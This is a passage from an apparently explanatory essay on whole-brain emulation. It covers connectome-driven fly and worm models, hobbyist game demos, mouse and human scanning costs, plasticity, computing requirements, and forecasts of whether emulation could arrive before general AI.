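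### How a trained interface can do the work

A brain model and a body model need something to connect them. If developers train the connection, it may become so capable that the brain model hardly matters.

Suppose that a leg must swing forward (+1) and then back (−1), and that two neurons in the brain model control it. On the first step they produce 3 and 1, and on the second they produce 1 and 2. Training can find weights that turn these numbers into the right movements:

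0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = +1

0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1

A different brain, whose neurons produce 2 and 1, then 1 and 1, gives exactly the same swing with weights of 2 and −3. The leg moves correctly with either brain, so we can't judge from its movement whether either one is a good copy.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated this on a much larger scale by using a worm's brain to make a simulated fly's body walk. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the sensory neurons in the worm's 302-neuron network. They didn't train the worm network. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, and rewarded it for matching the movements of real flies.

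The simulated fly, controlled by a worm's connectome, walked very realistically. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless" and argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the interface between the connectome and the body.

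One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* read it as a reply to Eon's "grandiose claims", but The Transmitter reports that the team began the project in December, before Eon released its video. The paper is relevant to those claims, but its warning applies only partly to Eon's fly. Eon chose output neurons that biologists had already linked to turning, grooming and feeding, rather than training an interface from scratch to make an arbitrary brain walk, so the brain model's activity has some biological meaning. The warning applies much better to the realistic walking, which came from the trained controllers.

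Developers can measure how much the connectome contributes by shuffling its connections and training the interface again. If the shuffled brain does just as well, the real wiring gave no advantage. Shiu's team ran a similar test on the brain model in 2024 and found that the real wiring mattered. Eon's post doesn't report such a test for the fly with a body.

Training isn't always a problem. Researchers in Tübingen and at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, built a model of part of the fly's visual system in which each unit corresponds to a real neuron and the connectome determines which units connect. According to Machine Learning for Science (2024), the model had 735 adjustable parameters, compared with billions in many artificial neural networks. After the researchers trained it to detect motion, it predicted the activity measured in real flies well across the motion-detecting system.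 This is better evidence than realistic behaviour, because the training didn't specify what each neuron should do.

### The male fly that played *Doom*

The FlyWire map stops at the neck. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with Janelia and other partners. An earlier version was already available in 2025. The map has about 166,700 neurons, and Google calls it the largest brain map to date. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) explains that it runs from the eyes, through the brain, to the circuits in the nerve cord that drive movement.

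A separate team has mapped another fly's brain and nerve cord together. Helen Yang, one of its members, says in Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* that it is hard to understand how information moves between the brain and the body without a map that joins them. The nerve cord matters for emulation because it contains much of the circuitry that controls walking. Modellers could eventually use it to replace controllers like Eon's, but they would still need to know how strongly each motor neuron pulls on each muscle, which the map doesn't show.

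Programmers found other uses for the data within days. On 6 September, the developer Alex Wormuth said he was training the fly's brain to play the video game *Doom*. As Gizmodo (2026) reports, each frame of the game stimulated the model's sensory neurons, and the program turned the brain's activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two neurons that release dopamine. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the map to play *Super Mario 64* and posted a video in which Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Others claimed to have flies that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* or traded cryptocurrency.

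Using the fruit fly brain map to play Mario or trade cryptocurrency doesn't validate the map's usefulness in the real world, although HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* says that such projects do. A randomly wired network could also make Mario bump into walls, and a program that buys cryptocurrency at random will make money whenever the price rises.

Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others, so it was barely using what it "saw". Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues did with the worm. Others used backpropagation to change the connectome itself, which after enough training produces an artificial neural network that started out with a fly's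 wiring.

The simulated dopamine signal in the *Doom* project can't teach the model anything unless the programmer also adds a rule for changing the strength of its synapses. In a living fly, dopamine from neurons like the simulated ones changes the strength of certain synapses, which helps the animal learn what to avoid.

Mineault still likes the projects, because they interest the public in neuroscience and a few may lead to real research. But he says running a full loop through an intact connectome remains a research problem. The games are therefore very weak evidence of how close anyone is to emulating a fly.

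### Fish and mice

Zebrafish larvae are the best vertebrates for recording a whole brain, because they are small and almost transparent. Scientists give the fish a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and film the brain through a microscope. The method covers about 80 per cent of the brain, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second. If a neuron fires ten times between two pictures, they can see that it was active but not when it fired. They also have to hold the fish's head still, so they can't see what its brain does while it swims freely.

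Several teams have imaged the larva's whole brain in enough detail to see synapses, and software has traced the neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that people were still proofreading the results in 2025. Modellers have therefore concentrated on particular circuits. One model, based on the wiring, accurately predicts activity in the circuit that keeps the eyes steady. Another has a simulated body and turns to follow moving patterns, as real larvae do. These models test more than a map does, but neither covers the whole brain.

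The fish may become more useful than the fly once the maps are finished, because a modeller could compare predicted activity with recordings across most of a vertebrate's brain, instead of checking a few neurons or watching whether a proboscis moves. Researchers have already set up a public test of how well models predict a fish larva's future brain activity from its past activity.

Scientists have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain. The largest dense map, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. It contains around 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and software found 523 million synapses among them, about ten times as many as in the FlyWire map. People had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

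Before the team removed the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can use the map to compare how a neuron behaved with what it was connected to. A related project trained an artificial neural network on recordings of this kind, and it predicted well how neurons would respond to new videos. The network learned from the neurons' activity and wasn't built from their wiring, so it is closer to engineered AI than to emulation.

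Nobody could simulate a working mouse from this cubic millimetre alone. Many of its neurons receive signals from outside the block, but the map shows only the cut ends of those connections, so a modeller would have to invent the missing input. The block also has no direct control over any muscles, so a simulation would produce no behaviour to test.

Success with flies may also be a poor guide to mice. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, while a mouse's cortex depends much more on learning. A model that gives every synapse the same strength can predict when a fly will stick out its proboscis. Such a model would probably do much worse at predicting which corridor a mouse will choose in a maze, because the mouse's memory of the maze is partly stored in the differences between its synapses.

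## What would a human brain require, and could it come before general AI?

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The costs of scanning a human brain and running the model grow with the brain's size, so we can estimate them roughly. It is much harder to estimate how long it would take to discover the rules by which a brain learns, and without those rules a copy couldn't do much of what people want from an emulation.

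### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain could take 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. These figures come from an Asimov Press essay by Max Schons, who led the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

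Imaging takes so long because the scan has to be extremely detailed. To follow the thinnest branches of a neuron, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across. A millimetre is 100,000 times that length, so a cubic millimetre contains:

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵ voxels

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes).

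A coarser scan would be far easier, because doubling the width of a voxel divides the number of voxels by eight. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to X-ray a whole human brain with voxels 300 nanometres across. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a human brain would take a little over two years. The images will show where the cells are and where the long fibres run, but they won't show individual synapses, so nobody could build a connectome from them.

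Wellcome's proofreading estimate works out to $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. This may be too low for the most difficult cells. Correcting just the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, a large cell in the cortex, takes a person about 40 hours, which costs $400 even at $10 an hour. However, about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are much smaller and simpler. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of "upwards of $1 billion" for the whole mouse, so the experts' figures differ several times over.

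### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's and 1,200 times as many neurons. If the technology had stayed as it was when Wellcome made its estimate, scanning a human brain would have been hopelessly expensive:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images, before compression | 1 exabyte | 2,400 exabytes |
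| Microscope time | 100 years | 240,000 years |
| Imaging cost | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading cost | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |

The human figures for microscope time and cost are simple extrapolations from the mouse, with imaging scaled up by brain volume and proofreading by number of neurons. Finishing the imaging in five years would take 48,000 microscopes. That may be too few, since Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year scan of a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes, not 20.

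Uncompressed, the images would take up about 15 per cent of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at roughly 16,000 exabytes in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, the images of a human brain would take up about 19 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

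The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Surgeons removed it from a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. Reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and had finished only 104 when the team released the data.

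### What could bring the price down

Proofreading was by far the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate, and AI is already reducing it. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that joins fragments of neurons. It generates many ways to fit the fragments together, and an artificial neural network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons assesses which results look like real cells. If a join would produce a neuron with an implausible shape, the program rejects it without human review.

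Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in the speed of proofreading, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If a person supervises throughout at $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million, which is close to Wellcome's lower figure divided by 84. A human brain would still take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion, so a million people working full time would need nine years. Human brains therefore require software that hardly ever needs a person's help. The 84-fold gain also came from high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that nobody has confirmed it would carry over to other data.

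Imaging may get cheaper too. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 16 times as wide, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which an ordinary light microscope can distinguish. Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes. They can also show which proteins are at a synapse, because technicians can attach a coloured dye to each kind.

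One team used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a single microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres and would need nearly 900,000 years for a human brain, longer than with electron microscopy. Another light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer resolution, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 per microscope, the equipment to finish in one year would cost about $4 billion. Nobody has built this combination, and the estimate excludes staff, chemicals and data processing. The cost would also rise if technicians had to stain and image the tissue several times to see all the relevant proteins.

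E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its scientists use viruses to deliver the genes for 18 harmless proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. There are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations, so two neighbouring neurons rarely have the same one. If tracing software loses track of a branch, it can search for the same combination of proteins on the other side of the gap. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But only living neurons can make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

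Because of these advances, Schons now thinks a project could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In his Asimov Press essay, he estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions. $100 billion is a huge sum for neuroscience, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about that much capital spending every seven weeks in 2026, so whether the cost is prohibitive depends on how much somebody wants the result.

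To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost of reconstructing each neuron would have to fall 10,000-fold, from about $100 in recent projects on small animals to about one cent. It has already fallen 165-fold in roughly 40 years, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome.

### What a connectome leaves unknown

Researchers who model small animals' brains can fill some of the gaps in a connectome by recording the neurons' activity before the scan, but this won't work for a whole human brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can image individual neurons only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Recording neurons this way also requires genetic changes that surgeons can't safely make in people. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single fine probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

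Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in animals whose brains scientists can both scan and record. Modellers would then use that relationship to estimate the behaviour of neurons in larger brains from the neurons' shape and chemistry. This is sensible, but it assumes that what they learn about a fish or a fly also holds for a person. Neurons in macaque monkeys receive between a fifth and a half as many synaptic inputs as the equivalent neurons in mice, so a rule that works well for mice could be quite wrong for primates.

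Plasticity is a harder problem. In one common learning rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron and weakens when it fires just after. The size of the change may also depend on dopamine, recent activity and sleep.

A scan shows the results of these changes but not the rule that produced them. Suppose two synapses in an image are the same size, but one has grown over the past hour and the other has shrunk. A modeller can't tell from their size which one grew, or how either will change next.

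Small errors in the rule can have large effects. Suppose a synapse goes through 1,000 strengthening events and 1,000 weakening events each day, and each event changes its strength by 0.1 per cent. The changes almost exactly cancel. Now suppose the modeller has the weakening slightly wrong, at 0.09 per cent. Over one day the synapse in the model grows by:

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10

In an invented example, a simulated synapse might be 10 per cent stronger after a day and twice as strong after a week. A real brain wouldn't be so fragile, because living neurons have ways of pulling their synapses back towards a normal range, but the modeller would have to reproduce those mechanisms accurately too.

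Researchers could learn the rules by measuring the same synapses before and after they change. But the methods that show a synapse in full detail kill the tissue, so they provide only one measurement of each synapse. Researchers could instead grow thousands of similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and preserve them at different times. That might work, but neurons in a dish don't have the same surroundings as neurons in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity even for larval zebrafish. They also point out that studying learning in mice would mean mapping several brains, which is too expensive even for small volumes.

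One reason for optimism is that people differ much less in the molecules that store memories than in the memories themselves. If researchers worked out how those molecules store memories in one person, they could probably reuse most of the work for the next.

### What a frozen copy could do

A model without plasticity would have the original brain's memories but couldn't form new lasting ones. It might be able to hold a short conversation, because a brain can keep some information in mind through continuing activity, but it wouldn't remember the conversation an hour later.

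The closest human parallel to a frozen model is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could talk normally and remembered much of his earlier life, but scientists he had known for years had to reintroduce themselves. He could still learn some new manual skills, which a completely frozen model couldn't do.

Such a copy would still be useful to scientists, who could restart it from the same state as often as they liked. But it would make a poor employee, because an accountant who can't remember a new client or a change in the tax rules needs constant reminders. Language models also have fixed weights while people use them, but they can work from notes and long prompts because their developers trained them to. Without such training, a copied human brain would have to rely on its existing habits.

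Some drugs can stop people from learning without stopping them from thinking. People who take a large dose of a sedative such as midazolam before a medical procedure may answer questions during it and remember nothing afterwards. Hanson argued that brains must be robust because people can do most of their work on a moderate dose of a drug. His observation is some evidence that a brain model could still think if it got a neuron's immediate responses slightly wrong, but much weaker evidence that it could still learn if it got plasticity wrong.

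### How many chips?

Most of the arithmetic in a detailed brain model comes from its synapses. A human brain has at least 100 trillion of them. If the program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, and each update takes ten operations, it needs:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 updates a second × 10 operations = 10¹⁹ operations a second

Schons gives about the same figure in his Asimov Press essay. For a model that divides each neuron into five compartments, the requirement is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers widely use for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so running that model at the speed of a living brain would take:

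1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 200,000 chips

A more efficient program would need fewer updates. Recordings from people suggest that many neurons fire only a few times a second or less, so a given synapse receives no signal during nearly all of those 10,000 updates. The program can wait until a signal arrives, then calculate everything that has happened at the synapse since the last one.

But the program still has to store every synapse, including the quiet ones. Schons estimates that a human brain model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them. He estimates 20,000 chips, compared with about 20 for a mouse. Memory could therefore determine how many chips the model needs, even if fewer could handle the arithmetic.

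Estimates of the arithmetic required are very uncertain. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while Schons estimates 50 to 100 times as many. They agree that memory would be 1 to 2 terabytes. Both estimates would be far too low if a working model needed detailed chemistry inside every synapse.

Moving data between chips is another problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from each other. At the slowest speed, five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours.

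The Fudan simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but not a human brain's wiring. The team estimated the connections from brain scans with voxels three millimetres across, each covering about two million neurons on average. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. After they tuned the model to match a volunteer's brain scans, its activity in the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the real measurements. The simulation is good evidence that existing computers can hold a network of that size, but it provides very little evidence about whether the network would think like a person.

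Running a human emulation would also be expensive. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, 1,000 times the $40 an hour assumed earlier for Hanson's copied accountant. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would take about 20 years to fall to $40 an hour. The first emulations would therefore be used for scientific research rather than as cheap labor.

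### When might each arrive?

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. In Asimov Press, he calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He adds that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which could delay a human emulation until almost the end of the century.

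He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. A copy of a particular person, with that person's memories, would probably come later.

Forecast dates for general AI have mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines general AI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power. Some leaders of AI companies expect general AI within one to four years.

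The largest recent survey of AI researchers gives a later date, with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Full automation also depends on whether employers adopt the machines, but such a large gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

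The race is not as close as Schons's late 2040s and the survey's 2047 make it look. Schons's date assumes that a lot goes well, while 2047 is a median, meant to be equally likely to be too early or too late. The survey also set a higher standard than most definitions of general AI, and it took place in 2023, when models were much less capable than they are now. Experts have since tended to underestimate progress in AI, whereas people who forecast brain simulations have often been much too optimistic, as Markram was when he expected a simulated human brain within ten years.

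Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median estimates were 50 per cent for machine learning, 15 per cent for brain simulation, 10 per cent for other designs, and 20 per cent for no such system ever existing. One expert cited the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals as a reason to doubt that emulation would come soon.

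This isn't quite a forecast of whether emulation will come before general AI, because an AI could do most human work without having any experiences. More relevantly, 89 per cent of the experts surveyed thought a computer with subjective experience was unlikely to arrive before general AI. Most also thought a brain simulation could have such experience, so they presumably don't expect a human emulation to come first either. Caviola and Saad warn that the 89 per cent figure may partly reflect the experts' confidence that general AI is near and their greater uncertainty about when a computer will have subjective experience.

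### Why the two dates are connected

It is tempting to treat the forecasts as two independent races, in which emulation wins if it is lucky and AI is unlucky. But faster progress in AI makes both dates earlier. In this invented example, AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly:

| Progress in AI | General AI | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2035 | 2045 |
| Slow | 2060 | 2070 |

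In this example, emulation has an even chance of arriving in 2045, and general AI has an even chance of arriving as late as 2060. If the dates were independent, there would be a one in four chance of both happening, with emulation coming first. But this never happens in the example, because emulation arrives in 2045 only with the help of quick progress that has already produced general AI.

Brain emulation depends only loosely on progress toward general AI. PATHFINDER is a narrow system, and software like it could become good enough to trace a whole human brain even if general AI stalled. Microscopes and chemistry could also improve independently of AI. Emulation would probably have its best chance of coming first if general AI were long delayed, either because current methods stopped improving or because governments agreed to halt the most powerful systems. Such an agreement would have to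 exempt tracing software, and someone would have to spend far more on brain research than anyone does now.

AI also can't speed up every part of the work. Suppose a human emulation would take 30 years, half of it spent on software and analysis and half in the laboratory. If AI did the first half 100 times as fast, the total would be:

15 ÷ 100 + 15 ≈ 15.2 years

Better AI analysis could shorten the project only by about half, because the laboratory work would remain. Schons also doubts that progress will be rapid. In his Asimov Press essay, he says the main bottlenecks involve handling biological tissue, at speeds that depend on chemistry and physics. Many steps also have to wait for earlier ones. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, and AI might design better experiments, so the laboratory half might take less than 15 years. But it will probably shrink more slowly than the time it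 takes to trace a neuron.

Brain research could speed up AI in return, which might frustrate people who support emulation because they want it to arrive before general AI. Modellers have to find out how real neurons learn long before they can copy a whole person. If a discovery explained how people learn from so few examples, AI developers could use it straight away in an artificial neural network, without scanning anything. Schons counts this as a benefit, since he hopes brain models will reveal biological solutions that engineers can use elsewhere.

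The effect has probably been small in recent years, because most advances in AI have come from more computing power, more data and trial and error. It could grow if emulation research succeeds, which is when its supporters would most want to avoid helping competing approaches to AI.

### If general AI comes first

General AI could make emulation arrive much sooner, but probably not immediately. It would still have to learn the rules of plasticity, and human neurons grown from stem cells usually take months to mature. It would then have to test the whole method on mice or other animals. A careful test would check that a copied mouse learns as the original did, not only that it moves realistically for a minute. If the copy failed because a measurement was missing, researchers would need another brain and another scan.

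Zanichelli and colleagues think that with enough investment, imaging a whole human brain could take roughly a year. A very well-funded project could buy more microscopes and finish sooner, but it would still have to wait weeks for the chemicals to preserve, stain and expand the tissue. A year therefore looks close to the minimum time between general AI and a human brain emulation, and several years is more likely if the first attempts go wrong.

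Even a short delay matters to people who want emulations to make the arrival of general AI safer. One proposal is to copy a few trusted people and run the copies quickly, so that they can supervise AI systems that work too fast for ordinary humans. But the first emulations would arrive too late for the earliest decisions and might not run fast. Each would also tie up thousands of chips that could run many AI systems instead.

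A copy might also be less trustworthy than the original. Small changes in brain chemistry can affect a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its connections change might start out normal and gradually become a different person. Its supervisors would have to check it carefully, even though they had hoped it would solve the problem of checking AI.

Another proposal is to use an emulation as a source of human values, which developers could study or build into an AI. Schons took up brain emulation with a similar hope, but says he is now less certain because AI is developing so quickly. Language models already learn a great deal about people's values from text, and developers can ask living people about the rest. An emulation might reveal how somebody's opinions would change after years of thought, but this is one of the hardest things to copy because the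 emulation's plasticity would have to be very accurate.

Brain emulation would still have scientific and medical uses if general AI came first. General AI might find other ways to answer some of the same questions, but it would still need evidence about real brains, which a good emulation could provide.

People who want to survive as emulations have the least reason to care whether emulation or general AI comes first. They can arrange to have their brains preserved after death until scanning is possible. This works only if the preservation keeps the details a scan would need, and nobody yet knows exactly which details those are.
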